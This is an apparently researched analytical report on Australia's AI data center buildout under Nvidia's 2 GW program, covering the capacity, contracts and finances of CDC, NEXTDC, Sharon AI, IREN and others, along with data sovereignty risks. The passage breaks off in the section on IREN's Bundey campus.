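Monash University in Melbourne is working with CDC, Nvidia and the computer maker Dell on MAVERIC, a supercomputer for AI research. CDC calls it the first AI supercomputer in Australian higher education. Its intended uses include drug discovery, genomics, materials science and training language models, according to *Dell bolsters Australia's sovereign AI ambitions with high-performance computing infrastructure*, a profile from Austrade, the government's trade and investment agency. Researchers could train models on sensitive data, such as medical records, without sending it overseas.

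MAVERIC uses Nvidia's GB200 NVL72 racks, from the generation before Vera Rubin. CDC provides the cooling. Its buildings circulate the same water through sealed pipes, so their main cooling doesn't consume water. CDC has used this system for more than 18 years, and it designs its halls to cool equipment of very different densities.

In its profile, Austrade repeats Dell's figure of "up to 25×" better energy efficiency than traditional systems. That is a supplier's best case, and Austrade doesn't identify which traditional systems were compared. Cooling would account for only part of the gain, since newer processors also do much more work per watt.

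A research system like this uses very little of a landlord's capacity. Eight GB200 racks hold 576 GPUs and need about 1 MW, at roughly 125 kW per rack. CDC's American customer has reserved 555 MW.

#### What Nvidia's announcement added

Nvidia's announcement added almost nothing measurable for CDC. Infratil had published the 550 MW and 810 MW figures two months earlier, and CDC still had 810 MW under construction on September 30, three weeks after Nvidia's release. CDC confirmed another 70 MW of contracts on September 16, but Infratil's *Data centre demand drives growth and guidance increase* doesn't connect them with Nvidia.

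CDC's data centers already had Nvidia's DGX-Ready certification before the partnership. The certification covers sites suitable for Nvidia's own line of AI servers. In March, CDC showed investors a picture of a Vera Rubin rack as an example of equipment it could host, noting that the picture didn't show an existing customer's installation.

CDC also has a financial reason to like Nvidia's newer designs. In an example from the March presentation, a site has 130 MW, of which 100 MW goes to computers and 30 MW to cooling and other overheads. If customers accept coolant at 45°C, the overheads fall to 11 MW and the site can power 119 MW of computers. CDC labels the figures as illustrative, but even half that gain would let it rent out more capacity without a larger grid connection.

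### NEXTDC

NEXTDC is listed on the Australian stock exchange. Its traditional business is running colocation data centers in or near the main cities. Many customers share each building and connect to each other's networks. Its recent growth has come mainly from much larger contracts.

| Region | Built, June 30, 2026 (MW) | In progress (MW) | Contracted (MW) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| New South Wales and ACT | 119 | 273 | 364 |
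| Victoria | 135 | 236 | 352 |
| Rest of Australia | 24 | 13 | 14 |
| **Australia** | **278** | **522** | **730** |
| Overseas | 10 | 15 | 10 |

NEXTDC is planning about another 2,100 MW in Australia, much of it without development approval. More than half would be at M5, a Melbourne site for up to 1,200 MW that NEXTDC bought in June 2026. In August, it had no customer for the site.

Most of the 522 MW is at three sites: S4 in Sydney (250 MW), and M3 (165 MW) and M2 (60 MW) in Melbourne. M2 and M3 are working data centers that are being extended, but builders at S4 had laid only the first concrete slab by August. That is hard to reconcile with NEXTDC's definition of "in progress" as electrical and mechanical fit-out. DC Byte's stricter method would probably exclude S4.

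#### Contracts and the order backlog

NEXTDC's contracted capacity tripled in about a year, from 245 MW to 740 MW. Roughly 250 MW of the increase came from contracts that NEXTDC (2026) announced in April. These probably include the S4 lease, which dates from the same month. NEXTDC describes the M3 and S4 tenants only as hyperscale customers.

The order backlog, which NEXTDC calls its forward order book, is the 565 MW that customers have contracted but aren't yet paying for. It includes only binding contracts and excludes options, reservations and memoranda of understanding. That makes it a firmer number than most in this industry. NEXTDC expects customers to start paying for it on this schedule:

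| Year to June 30 | Capacity that starts earning revenue (MW) |
| --- | --- |
| 2027 | 197 |
| 2028 | 221 |
| 2029 | 80 |
| 2030 | 67 |

The 2027 figure is more than three times the 64 MW that NEXTDC added in the previous year, so the company will have to add capacity much faster even for the first step. NEXTDC said in August that the main construction projects were on schedule.

#### OpenAI

In December 2025, NEXTDC signed a memorandum of understanding with OpenAI for a large AI campus at S7, NEXTDC's site in Eastern Creek, western Sydney. Such a memorandum usually records what two companies hope to do and doesn't oblige either to go ahead.

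By August 2026 the project had made little visible progress. NEXTDC still listed S7, with about 550 MW planned, under design and town planning, and construction could not start without development approval. NEXTDC did not mention OpenAI, the prospective customer, in its annual results announcement. The backlog excludes memoranda, so the agreement by itself adds nothing to the 740 MW. It is very unlikely that much of S7 will be running by the end of 2027.

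#### Funding

NEXTDC arranged A$9.75 billion of new capital in the year from August 2025:

- A$5.8 billion of senior debt, which lenders can reclaim before other creditors
- A$1.7 billion of hybrid securities, of which it had issued A$1 billion
- A$1.5 billion of new shares
- A$750 million of subordinated notes, which rank behind the senior debt

The hybrids have a 100-year term, and NEXTDC can defer interest, so they behave partly like equity. The subordinated notes cost a fixed 8.2% a year after hedging, noticeably more than CDC's ordinary bonds.

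NEXTDC had A$8.7 billion in cash and undrawn commitments, enough to cover about a year and a half of spending at the planned rate. None of its debt falls due before December 2029. It is considering outside partners to share the cost of its biggest sites, S4, S7 and M5.

NEXTDC's reported profit is a misleading guide to how much cash it has. It made A$82 million after tax in the year to June 2026, but only because it changed its accounting to recognize gains in the value of M3 and S4. Under the old method it would have lost A$104 million. A company that builds quickly can make such losses even when every contract is sound, because it incurs interest, staff and depreciation costs before it receives most of the rent.

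#### Which sites use DSX?

In Nvidia's release, David Dzienciol, NEXTDC's chief customer and commercial officer, said the company's infrastructure includes "AI factories built on NVIDIA DSX". Nvidia named none of the sites, and NEXTDC's results announcement from two weeks earlier doesn't use the term DSX.

M2 is NEXTDC's most obvious candidate for a DSX site, because the 60 MW under construction there is for dense equipment with liquid cooling piped to the chips. NEXTDC is also adding 2 MW in Adelaide and 4 MW in Perth for AI customers. But liquid cooling alone doesn't make a building a DSX site, and NEXTDC doesn't identify the hardware or design at any of the three.

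Nvidia's announcement added nothing to NEXTDC's published plans except the reference to DSX. It included no new site, contract or megawatt figure for the company.

### AirTrunk

AirTrunk builds very large data centers, mainly for hyperscalers. A group led by the American investment firm Blackstone bought it in 2024 at a valuation of more than A$24 billion. The Canadian pension manager CPP Investments took a minority stake. AirTrunk's established Australian campuses are at Huntingwood and Lane Cove in Sydney and at Derrimut in Melbourne. It also operates in Asia.

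At the time of the sale, Blackstone said AirTrunk had more than 800 MW committed to customers. That figure is two years old and covered the whole Asia-Pacific region, so it can't be compared with the Australian figures for CDC and NEXTDC.

Nvidia described AirTrunk as expanding "AI-ready powered shells across the region", with equipment for direct-to-chip liquid cooling. This is more than a powered shell, strictly defined, where the tenant installs the cooling. "AI-ready" probably means AirTrunk provides the heavy electrical supply and at least part of the liquid cooling system, leaving the racks and the rest of the fit-out to the tenant. Nvidia didn't specify who supplies the coolant distribution units.

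The arrangement suits hyperscalers, which often have their own designs for the inside of a hall. Pipes, pumps and outdoor coolers are also much easier to install during construction than afterwards. An owner that installs them then can attract AI tenants without choosing the tenants' computers.

AirTrunk's contribution is the vaguest of the three. Nvidia gave no capacity, site, customer or date for it, and "across the region" may include countries other than Australia. Damien Spillane, AirTrunk's chief customer and innovation officer, spoke about demand in Australia but made no specific commitment there. The announcement connected AirTrunk's powered shells with Nvidia's program but did not show that AirTrunk would build more of them.

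### How much could count toward the 2 gigawatts?

The companies haven't said how much of the 2 GW will be operating by the end of 2027, as ChannelNews noted in *Nvidia Backs Massive 2GW Australian AI Data Centre Buildout*. CDC's and NEXTDC's contract schedules allow a rough estimate for those two companies, including small amounts of overseas capacity.

NEXTDC's schedule implies about 310 MW of newly billed capacity between July 2026 and December 2027, if the 2028 financial year's additions arrive evenly. In September, CDC still had about 750 MW to deliver. If it delivers the 555 MW contract at a steady pace over two years, a little over 200 MW will be in service by the end of 2027. Completing all its other contracts by then would add roughly another 200 MW. The total for both companies would then be around 700 MW, about a third of the target.

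The total is much larger if it counts buildings instead of working computers, as Nvidia's wording allows. CDC and NEXTDC have 1,330 MW under construction in Australia, two-thirds of 2 GW, but some of these buildings won't be finished until 2028 or 2029.

It's also unclear how much of this space will hold Nvidia hardware. Neither CDC's American customer nor the tenants of M3 and S4 have been named, and some hyperscalers design their own AI processors. If one of them fills its space with its own processors, the buildings will add to Australia's AI capacity but not to Nvidia's program.

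CDC and NEXTDC have limited room left for companies that still need space for Nvidia GPUs. Counting both running and unfinished buildings, CDC has about 260 MW that isn't under contract, and NEXTDC has about 85 MW. At Nvidia's ratio of 2.5 kW per GPU, including overheads, that is enough for roughly 140,000 GPUs or somewhat more. A neocloud that needs hundreds of megawatts by 2027 must already have a lease, find another landlord or build its own data center.

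## Sharon AI, Megaport and ResetData: renting out computing in Australia

Sharon AI, Megaport and ResetData sell computing instead of data center space. Sharon AI has published by far the largest plans of the three, and it leases its data halls from landlords such as NEXTDC. By November 2026 it had signed contracts worth about US$9.6 billion. In the quarter to September 30, however, it lost US$43.8 million on revenue of US$9.9 million, according to company filings cited in *What Does Sharon AI Do?* (Sean, 2026).

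### How a GPU cloud makes money

A customer that needs thousands of GPUs usually reserves a cluster, a group of servers on one fast network, for several years. Smaller users can rent GPUs by the hour. A customer that only wants answers from a model can pay for inference by use, typically per million tokens, without managing any GPUs. With hourly rental and pay-by-use inference, the provider bears the cost of idle GPUs.

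Sharon AI mostly sells reserved clusters on five-year take-or-pay contracts, which means the customer pays for its capacity even if it doesn't use it. James Manning, the chief executive, described a typical contract to investors in August, according to the transcript in Stock Alarm's *Q2 2026 Earnings Conference Call* (2026). The customer pays part of the price in advance, which helps Sharon AI order the GPUs. Delivery takes three to four months and installation two to four weeks, so monthly revenue starts in about the fifth month. When the contract ends, Sharon AI can rent the same GPUs to another customer at the going rate.

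Billing for a cluster starts only after the customer has tested and accepted it. Customers have paid deposits of about US$0.8 billion, but most of that money typically stays in escrow until acceptance, according to Sean. Sharon AI has to pay for hardware and data halls in the meantime.

A rough example shows what the rent has to cover. Suppose a GPU costs US$50,000, including its share of the server, network and storage, and needs 1.8 kW. (The power figure comes from Sharon AI's largest contract; the price is an assumption.) The yearly costs would be about:

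- US$10,000 for the equipment, spread over five years
- US$2,000 in interest, at 8% on an average debt of half the purchase price
- US$4,900 for space, at NEXTDC's average revenue of A$3.9 million per megawatt
- US$1,100 for electricity at A$100 per megawatt-hour, if the landlord bills for it separately

That comes to US$18,000 a year, or a little over US$2 per hour, before staff, repairs and tax. At a price of US$3.50 an hour, the owner would have to rent out the GPU almost 60% of the time to cover these costs. A take-or-pay contract removes the uncertainty about how much of the time it will be rented, provided the customer can pay for the whole term.

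Equipment and interest make up two-thirds of the cost in this example, so a neocloud's profit depends heavily on how long its GPUs stay in demand.

### How many GPUs has Sharon AI installed?

Nvidia's figure of up to 68,000 GPUs is close to Sharon AI's target. In August, Manning told investors to expect more than 64,000 by mid-2027, all for signed contracts. His figure covered Australia and New Zealand, and Nvidia's probably does too, although its announcement was about Australia.

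Sharon AI hasn't published a count of working GPUs in its recent results, but the number can be roughly estimated from its revenue, which was running at about US$50 million a year in September. At US$3 to US$4 per GPU-hour, roughly 1,400 to 1,900 GPUs would earn that much, which is less than 3% of 68,000.

This estimate fits the clusters Sharon AI has described. The company planned a cluster of about 1,000 B200 GPUs at NEXTDC's M3 site in Melbourne, and in August it handed a cluster of newer B300 GPUs to a customer. The estimate also fits the accounts, which list US$89 million of technology equipment in service.

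Many more GPUs may be in the halls awaiting tests. On September 30 Sharon AI had another US$1.39 billion of construction in progress. At US$50,000 each, that would buy nearly 28,000 GPUs, but some of the money probably went to other work or to equipment that hadn't arrived.

Sharon AI expects to be billing customers for 30 MW of its 129 MW of contracted capacity from January 2027. The 30 MW is enough for perhaps 16,000 GPUs. The company is aiming for annualized revenue of US$400 million to US$450 million that month, which depends on two big clusters passing their customers' tests in December and January.

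In August, Manning named late hardware and unfinished data centers as the main risks to the schedule. By November, according to Sean, power was on at all 12 sites with contracted customers, and delayed acceptance tests were holding up revenue. That is progress, since a delayed test is usually much easier to fix than a missing grid connection. But the company hasn't yet shown that it can bring a very large cluster into paid service.

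#### Leases and power

Sharon AI's best-documented lease is for 50 MW at NEXTDC's M3 site in Melbourne. Tan (2025) reported it in November 2025 in *Sharon AI signs 50MW lease agreement with NEXTDC in Melbourne, Australia*. NEXTDC also reports a lease to a single hyperscale customer at M3, which presumably covers a different part of the site. Capital Brief's *Sharon AI shares surge on USD1.25b GPU cloud deal, Canva customer reveal* gave Sharon AI's total capacity with NEXTDC as up to 54 MW across Melbourne and Sydney.

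Its other landlords include GreenSquareDC and DigiCo, according to edgar.tools' *SharonAI Holdings Inc*, which summarizes the company's annual report. In August Sharon AI also announced 80 MW in Australia with a partner it didn't name, bringing its secured capacity to 212 MW, for deployment by the end of 2027. "Secured" means Sharon AI has arranged the space, but 92 MW of the total had no customer at the time.

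The 129 MW under contract in November works out to about 1.9 kW for each of the 68,000 GPUs. That is less than Nvidia and Supermicro allow for Vera Rubin, probably mainly because Sharon AI is installing the earlier Blackwell generation. It expects its first Vera Rubin GPUs in late 2027 or 2028.

Even the full 212 MW would be about a tenth of Nvidia's 2 GW target. Some of it is in New Zealand, and some is in NEXTDC's halls, so it can't simply be added to the landlords' figures.

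#### Debt

Sharon AI raised about US$2.2 billion between December 2025 and August 2026. *Sharon AI seals USD $1.32 billion cloud deal in NZ* (Mitchell, 2026) lists two issues of convertible notes, one of US$350 million at 6% interest and one of US$700 million at 4.75%. Convertible notes are debt that holders can exchange for shares. Interest on the two issues comes to about US$54 million a year, slightly more than the company's annualized revenue in September.

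That isn't an immediate danger, because Sharon AI had US$1.9 billion in cash at the end of June, according to Quartr's *SharonAI (SHAZ) Q2 2026 earnings summary* (2026). But at US$50,000 each, 68,000 GPUs would cost US$3.4 billion. Sharon AI has said it will need more debt, equity or asset-backed finance, and in August Manning said talks with lenders were well advanced.

### Who are Sharon AI's customers?

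Sharon AI announced its main contracts between February and August 2026. The last column shows the price per GPU-hour, calculated by dividing each contract's value by the GPU-hours in its term. These prices are approximate because some contracts also include storage.

| Customer | Value (US$) | Term | GPUs | Location | Price per GPU-hour |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nvidia | 4.88 billion | 6 years | Up to 40,000 GB300 | Australia | 2.32 |
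| Unnamed "global AI lab" | 1.32 billion | 5 years | Not disclosed | New Zealand | – |
| ESDS, an Indian cloud company | 1.25 billion | 5 years | About 8,200 B300 | Australia | 3.48 |
| Unnamed global technology company | 950 million | 5 years | Not disclosed | Australia | – |
| Unnamed global AI platform | 373 million | 5 years | 2,048 B300 | Australia | 4.16 |

The US$1.32 billion contract, signed in July, will not add to Australian capacity because Sharon AI will serve the customer from New Zealand. Revenue will start in the first half of 2027. Sharon AI has not named the customer, an AI lab, or the data center operator. *Sharon AI signs billion-dollar cloud agreement* (Gliddon, 2026) gives the contract's value as A$1.88 billion.

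It isn't clear how many GPUs the lab will get. Between June and July, Sharon AI's contracted capacity rose by 14 MW and its planned deployment by at least 7,000 GPUs, but Mitchell noted the company hadn't said how much of the increase came from this contract. Manning said the lab wants 10 petabytes of storage for every 1,000 GPUs, more than three times the standard design.

The ESDS contract is similar in size but separate, and its GPUs will be in an Australian NEXTDC data center. Sharon AI had to deliver the GPUs by September 16. ESDS would pay US$250 million a year, five times what Sharon AI was earning from all its customers in September, so Sharon AI can't have been billing for the full cluster by then.

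The ESDS contract also shows the limits of a take-or-pay promise. ESDS must provide US$140 million in letters of credit or bank guarantees, about seven months of payments on a five-year contract. If it stopped paying, Sharon AI would have that security but would need another tenant for 8,200 aging GPUs. In today's market it could probably find one, perhaps at a higher price. IT Brief Australia reported that the headline contract total is customers' estimated committed spending over the full terms, so receiving all of it depends on every customer staying solvent.

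Nvidia itself has committed to just over half of the US$9.6 billion as a guaranteed minimum. Sharon AI plans to resell those GPUs to other companies at higher prices and share the extra revenue with Nvidia. The rate of US$2.32 is only slightly above the costs in the earlier example, so Sharon AI needs outside customers to make much money from this part of its business.

TNW argued that the industry is committing capacity "well in advance of the demand that would justify it". Sharon AI's other contracts, worth about US$4.7 billion, are evidence against that. Manning also said potential customers had asked for hundreds of thousands of GB300s when he had 40,000 to offer, but asking doesn't commit them to buy, and one AI company can ask several neoclouds to meet the same need. The rising price is better evidence of a shortage. The AI platform that signed in August agreed to pay about 20% more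 per B300 than ESDS had.

### Megaport and nearby inference

Megaport runs a network that lets companies use software to set up private connections between data centers and cloud providers, without ordering a new cable each time. Its subsidiary Latitude.sh rents out dedicated physical servers, including servers with GPUs, so the two companies can offer customers both computing and the connection to it.

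Nvidia said that the combination "brings AI processing closer to users", which reduces latency, the delay before data arrives. It gave no Australian site, GPU count or power capacity for Megaport, so the company's share of the 2 GW, if any, is unknown.

The claim about delay is easier to check, because the speed of light sets a minimum. Light travels through optical fiber at about 200,000 kilometers per second, so every 100 km of distance adds at least one millisecond to a round trip. Actual times are longer because cables don't run straight and network equipment adds a little delay. Typical round-trip times from Sydney are roughly as follows.

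| Destination | Straight-line distance | Minimum round trip | Typical round trip |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Melbourne | 700 km | 7 ms | 11–15 ms |
| Perth | 3,300 km | 33 ms | 45–55 ms |
| Los Angeles | 12,100 km | 121 ms | 140–160 ms |
| Northern Virginia | 15,700 km | 157 ms | 200–220 ms |

A user in Melbourne who gets answers from Sydney instead of Los Angeles therefore saves around 0.13 seconds per round trip. The first request on a new secure connection may need three round trips, which raises the saving to about 0.4 seconds.

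This hardly matters for a chatbot, because a large model often takes longer than that to produce its first word and several seconds to finish an answer. An AI agent that makes 50 requests one after another would save about 6.5 seconds, but if each request needs two seconds of computing, the whole job still takes more than a minute and a half.

Voice applications are the strongest case for local inference. People in conversation usually leave only about 0.2 seconds between turns, and sending data from Australia to Virginia and back uses up all of that time, even before counting the model's processing time. Live translation and machine control also need short delays. Distance to users hardly matters for training, so an overseas AI lab can train a model in Melbourne as easily as in Texas.

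The claim is true, but it justifies having some inference capacity in each region, not building gigawatts of it. Domestic computers also aren't always the nearest ones. Users in Perth are closer to Singapore than to Sydney by some cable routes, and computers in Sydney or Melbourne reduce network delay less for them than for people on the east coast.

### ResetData and ProCan

ResetData's main selling point is data residency, meaning customers' data stays in Australia. Nvidia gave no location, capacity or GPU count for ResetData in its announcement, so no particular part of the buildout can be attributed to the company.

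Its one named user, the cancer program ProCan, measures thousands of proteins in tumor samples and looks for patterns that could help doctors choose a treatment. GPUs suit this work because each sample produces a lot of data and the important patterns may involve many proteins at once. An institute also might not want to send data from these samples overseas when it is linked to patients' medical histories.

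The announcement didn't include ProCan's results, the number of GPUs it used or what it paid. ResetData has a serious research user in ProCan, but a project like this could run on a small fraction of a megawatt.

### What Heidi and Atlassian do with Nemotron

In its announcement, Nvidia presented Heidi and Atlassian as examples of what Australian companies can build. Both use Nvidia's open Nemotron models. A company can download an open model, train it further on its own data and run it on any suitable computer. With a closed model, the company usually has to send its requests to the developer or to a cloud the developer has approved.

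Heidi makes software that listens to medical consultations and drafts the doctor's notes. It is using Nemotron 3 Ultra as a base and adding its own clinical training so that the model can use a patient's history, the current consultation and medical guidelines together. Nvidia published no accuracy figures for the resulting model.

Atlassian, which makes software for managing projects and sharing documents, uses Nvidia's technology in Rovo, its AI search tool and assistant. Semantic search finds documents by meaning, so a search for "holiday rules" can return a page titled "annual leave policy". Atlassian adapts its models through fine-tuning, in which a model learns from worked examples, and reinforcement learning, in which it learns from scores on its own attempts.

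Neither company promised to rent any of the new Australian capacity, but an open model lets them move to it. Heidi could run Nemotron at ResetData or Sharon AI and keep recordings in Australia. It could also do this on GPUs that Amazon or Microsoft operates in Sydney, so the local neoclouds will have to compete for such customers on price, availability and service.

### Who will get to use the computing?

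Nvidia promised "greater access" for Australian innovators and listed startups, universities and researchers among those who would benefit. It also said twice that the capacity would support "regional and global demand". It did not mention a share reserved for Australians, a discount or a public body that would allocate computing time.

Sharon AI's contracts suggest that most of the computing will go to large international customers. Its only publicly named Australian customer is Canva, the design software company. Canva, ESDS and another GPU cloud, GMI, signed contracts worth a total of US$1.3 billion in the first quarter. ESDS's share was US$1.25 billion, so Canva's was probably less than 1% of the US$8.8 billion that Sharon AI had signed by August. One of the unnamed customers could have Australian operations, but Sharon AI describes them all as global companies.

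The GPUs that Nvidia has guaranteed are unlikely to change this much. Manning expects to sell the vast majority to "AI natives", companies whose main product is AI, on take-or-pay terms of three to five years. Only a few will be available for short-term rental. He also wants customers for clusters of 500 or 1,000 GPUs, closer to what a successful Australian startup might need. But at US$3.50 per GPU per hour, renting 500 GPUs for three years would cost about US$46 million.

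Short-term rental is more realistic for a small team. At US$4 per GPU-hour, a server with eight GPUs would cost about US$23,000 a month. A university group could pay that for a short project, if a server were available. Australian researchers already appear in Sharon AI's publicity. *SHARON AI and VAST data launch InsightEngine in Australia*, a Data Centre Solutions article about a cluster at NEXTDC, described work at the University of New South Wales on smaller models that reason well.

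Universities can also use Australia's national research supercomputers in Canberra and Perth, where much of the computing time is awarded on the scientific merit of proposals. A private cloud has no duty to favor research over a customer that pays more. Monash is getting its own Nvidia machine, called MAVERIC.

TNW contrasted Australia's approach with the European Union's competition for AI "gigafactories", which uses state aid. The Australian program has no public subsidy, so taxpayers aren't paying for computers that foreign AI labs will use. Without a subsidy, the government also has less to bargain with if it wants a share of the computing for local researchers. It could still buy computing for them on the open market, or ask for a share in return for planning approval or grid access.

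Australians may benefit even if no capacity is reserved for them. More GPUs in the region should eventually lower prices and widen choice, and a neocloud with one large customer can afford engineers and equipment that also serve its smaller customers. But Sharon AI's price per B300 rose during 2026, and customers are signing up for most of the new capacity before it opens.

### What does "sovereign" mean here?

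Sharon AI and ResetData both market their services as sovereign. In the narrowest sense, this means that the data and the computers are in Australia. Austrade, the government's trade agency, used this sense in *Sharon AI and Cisco to launch AI factory in Australia*, describing a system that keeps all data and AI processing in the country. It linked the project to Australia's National AI Plan.

Some of Sharon AI's marketing is less specific about where data will stay. IT Brief New Zealand reports that the company is targeting customers that want their data to stay "in Australia or within the Asia-Pacific region". A hospital that must keep its data in Australia would need a contract that specifies Australia, because a New Zealand data center wouldn't meet that requirement.

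TNW made the main objection, which is that the processors, network, software and overall design are American even if the racks are in Australia. It called local hosting a "meaningful improvement" on sending data to Virginia, but not independence, and noted that Washington was already pressuring Australia over its regulation of online platforms.

Both sides are right about different risks. Local hosting helps organizations meet data residency rules. It also simplifies privacy compliance, because an Australian organization that sends personal information overseas generally remains responsible for how the recipient handles it. If an undersea cable fails, users in Australia can still reach computers hosted there.

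Keeping data in Australia offers limited protection against foreign legal powers. Under the CLOUD Act of 2018, American authorities can require a provider within US jurisdiction to hand over data it controls, even if the data is stored abroad. Sharon AI's shares trade on Nasdaq, and the company lists a US head office address in its filings. An American court could therefore have a strong claim to jurisdiction over it, perhaps stronger than its claim over an Australian company with no US business. Customers can reduce the risk by encrypting stored data and keeping the keys themselves, but the data normally has to be decrypted before a model can use it.

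The supply of GPUs is the largest remaining weakness. The US government controls exports of advanced AI chips and has changed the rules several times since 2022. If it restricted sales to Australia, which seems unlikely for a close ally, the installed GPUs would keep working, but operators would gradually run short of replacements and might lose software updates and technical support. Sharon AI also uses some AMD processors, which reduces its dependence on Nvidia but not on the United States. Taiwan makes most of Nvidia's and AMD's advanced chips, so a crisis there would interrupt supply even if the US allowed exports.

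Open models are more robust because a company that has downloaded Nemotron, for example, can keep using that version even if Nvidia stops releasing new ones. However, it will fall behind competitors with access to better models.

| Risk | Effect of hosting in Australia |
| --- | --- |
| Breach of a data residency rule | Removed, if backups and support staff's access also stay in Australia |
| Failure of an undersea cable | Much lower for local users |
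| US legal demand for data | Depends on the provider's ownership and US business |
| US limits on exports of new GPUs | Not removed; existing GPUs continue to work |
| Higher prices from Nvidia | Not removed |
| Shortage of computing for Australians | Not removed if foreign customers have reserved the capacity |

The last risk gets the least attention in the debate over American technology. In a severe shortage, an Australian hospital or university couldn't use a Melbourne cluster that an overseas company had reserved until 2031 unless that company released some GPUs or the government intervened in a private contract. A country that wants computing in an emergency needs its own machines or an enforceable right to use someone else's, and the partnership as announced doesn't provide Australia with either.

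## IREN and the Bundey campus in South Australia

IREN rents out GPUs, as Sharon AI does, but it also owns the land, grid connections and buildings. Although its headquarters are in Sydney, none of its operating capacity is in Australia. Its first announced Australian site is an 800 MW campus at Bundey, South Australia, which it expects to connect to the grid from 2028. On that schedule, no part of the campus will be running by the end of 2027, the date of Nvidia's 2 GW target.

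### From bitcoin to AI

IREN was founded in November 2018 and has traded on Nasdaq since November 2021, according to InTickers' *IREN Limited (IREN) Stock Analysis*. It began as a bitcoin miner. Bitcoin miners use specialized computers to try huge numbers of possible answers to a puzzle, competing for the new coins that the network pays to whoever finds a valid answer first. Electricity is their main running cost, so they look for places with cheap land and spare grid capacity. IREN built its sites in Texas and British Columbia, Canada.

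Those sites were useful for AI because they already had high-voltage connections, substations and transformers, which can take years to obtain. Much of the rest has to change, because mining computers can run in simple air-cooled sheds, need little data capacity and can shut down whenever power is expensive. Nvidia's current racks need liquid cooling and a fast network, and customers expect them to run nearly all the time.

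At Childress in Texas, IREN is adding liquid-cooled buildings beside its mining halls. It is also retiring miners to reuse their electrical equipment and buildings. These retirements were the main reason for US$639 million of write-downs in the year to June 2026, according to the trade site The Energy Mag.

| Period | AI cloud revenue (US$ million) | Bitcoin revenue (US$ million) |
| --- | --- | --- |
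| Year to June 2025 | 16 | 485 |
| Year to June 2026 | 129 | 578 |
| Quarter to September 2026 | 200 | 28 |

### Owning the site as well as the GPUs

IREN's largest contract shows how the model works. Microsoft agreed in November 2025 to pay about US$9.7 billion over five years for 76,000 GB300 GPUs at Childress. They will fill four buildings, Horizon 1 to 4, each with 50 MW for computers. BitcoinMiningStock's *IREN Limited Q1 FY2026 Earnings Call* gives IREN's target for operating earnings as 85% of the project's revenue, before interest, tax and depreciation. The rough arithmetic is:

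- Microsoft pays US$1.94 billion a year, or about US$2.90 per GPU-hour.
- At an 85% margin, IREN earns about US$8.2 billion over the five years.
- The GPUs and their associated equipment cost about US$5.7 billion. (A US$3.6 billion loan and Microsoft's US$1.9 billion prepayment cover 96% of this.)
- About US$2.5 billion is left for interest, the buildings and profit.

Renting the same 200 MW at NEXTDC's average revenue per megawatt would cost around US$2.7 billion over five years, at 70 US cents to the Australian dollar, which is more than the entire surplus. A tenant this large would get a better rate, but a price of US$2.90 an hour leaves little money for rent.

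IREN paid cash for its data center assets, which were on its books at US$6.6 billion in September. The buildings should last for 20 years or more, so IREN can use them for several generations of GPUs or borrow against them. Owning them also means IREN doesn't have to find a landlord with free space, which is useful in Australia, where CDC and NEXTDC have little left to lease.

IREN is paying about US$75,000 per GPU, including associated equipment, which also suggests that the US$50,000 assumed for Sharon AI was too low, at least for GB300s.

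The main disadvantage of owning is that IREN pays the early costs that Sharon AI leaves to its landlords and takes on the risk that construction costs more than planned. If demand for AI computing fell, both companies would struggle to rent out their GPUs. IREN would also have unfinished campuses, although Sharon AI would still owe rent on its leases. Owning looks like the better deal for a site with power and a creditworthy customer, but it is much riskier at a site like Bundey, which does not yet have power.

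A customer's credit rating also affects IREN's borrowing costs. The Microsoft loan has an annual interest rate of 6.0%. IREN borrowed US$2.4 billion at 9.0% for an expansion at Mackenzie in British Columbia, where the customers don't have investment-grade ratings. The extra three percentage points would cost US$72 million a year on the full amount.

### IREN's latest results

In the quarter to September 30, 2026, IREN made a net loss of US$263 million on revenue of US$228 million. AI cloud revenue almost tripled from the previous quarter. The main reason was the delivery of Horizon 1, which helped raise IREN's operating capacity from 41 MW to 93 MW, according to 金融界's *IREN(IREN.US)Q1 AI云收入环比暴增182% 200亿美元订单积压在手* (2026), a Chinese report on the results. The capacity figures include only power for computers.

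IREN reported a gross margin of 86% on its AI cloud business, but this can't account for the full depreciation of the GPUs. Under the Microsoft contract, the GPUs' purchase price spread over five years would alone equal almost 60% of revenue.

By the end of the quarter, the AI business was earning at a rate of US$1 billion a year, or about US$11 million per megawatt. Newer contracts pay US$22 million to US$40 million per megawatt, according to 金融界, with the top price for a short contract signed after the quarter ended. IREN also signed a contract for H100s, a GPU that Nvidia launched in 2022, at twice the price of an earlier contract at its Prince George site in British Columbia. The higher price partly supports Nvidia's claim that its hardware keeps its value, at least while GPUs are scarce.

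The order backlog was US$20.3 billion, as EconoTimes reported in *IREN Reports $200 Million in AI Cloud Revenue as Mining Income Slips* (2026). It breaks down as follows:

| Customer | Backlog (US$ billion) | Share |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Microsoft | 9.6 | 47% |
| Nvidia | 3.4 | 17% |
| AI developers, frontier labs and sales partners | 7.2 | 36% |

Nvidia is therefore a major customer of IREN as well as its supplier, and the two companies also have an investment arrangement. The third group includes contracts worth US$2.8 billion from July, according to Telecompaper's *Iren signs USD 2.8 bn in AI cloud contracts*. Some are for "bare metal" servers, which the customer manages itself, and others include IREN's software and support.

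IREN is spending far more than it earns. It had US$5.8 billion in cash at the end of September, some of it restricted, and net debt of US$4.4 billion. It still planned to spend US$15 billion by June 2027 and hadn't arranged funding for US$6 billion of that. Its adjusted operating earnings for the quarter were US$66 million, so nearly all of that US$6 billion will have to come from lenders, shareholders or customers' prepayments. Some recent customers have prepaid 45% to 55% of the cost of their GPUs, up from about a third in Microsoft's earlier deal.

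IREN has also pushed back its revenue target. In July, it was aiming for annualized AI revenue of more than US$4 billion by the end of 2026. In November, it moved the date to January 2027, or possibly late February, citing changes requested by customers and the timing of suppliers' deliveries. Three brokerages then cut their price targets for the shares. The largest cut was Cantor Fitzgerald's, from US$99 to US$47, according to EconoTimes' *Three Brokerages Lower IREN Price Targets After AI Cloud Revenue Jump* (2026). The delay is short by construction standards, but a lower share price makes it more expensive to raise money by selling shares, and Bundey will need a lot of it.

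### What IREN has at Bundey

Bundey is a rural district about 125 km northeast of Adelaide. It attracts IREN because it has a large new substation on the transmission line being built between South Australia and New South Wales. On June 3, 2026, IREN (2026) announced that it had signed an agreement to connect a campus there. The *IREN* entry on Baxtel, a directory site, names the other party as ElectraNet, which runs the state's transmission network.

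The agreement gives IREN four 330-kilovolt "feeder exits", which are positions in the substation where a customer's line can leave, each with its own switches and circuit breakers. Split equally, 800 MW would be 200 MW per exit, or about 350 amps at that voltage. A 330-kilovolt line can usually carry several times as much, so the four exits probably provide backup and let IREN build in stages.

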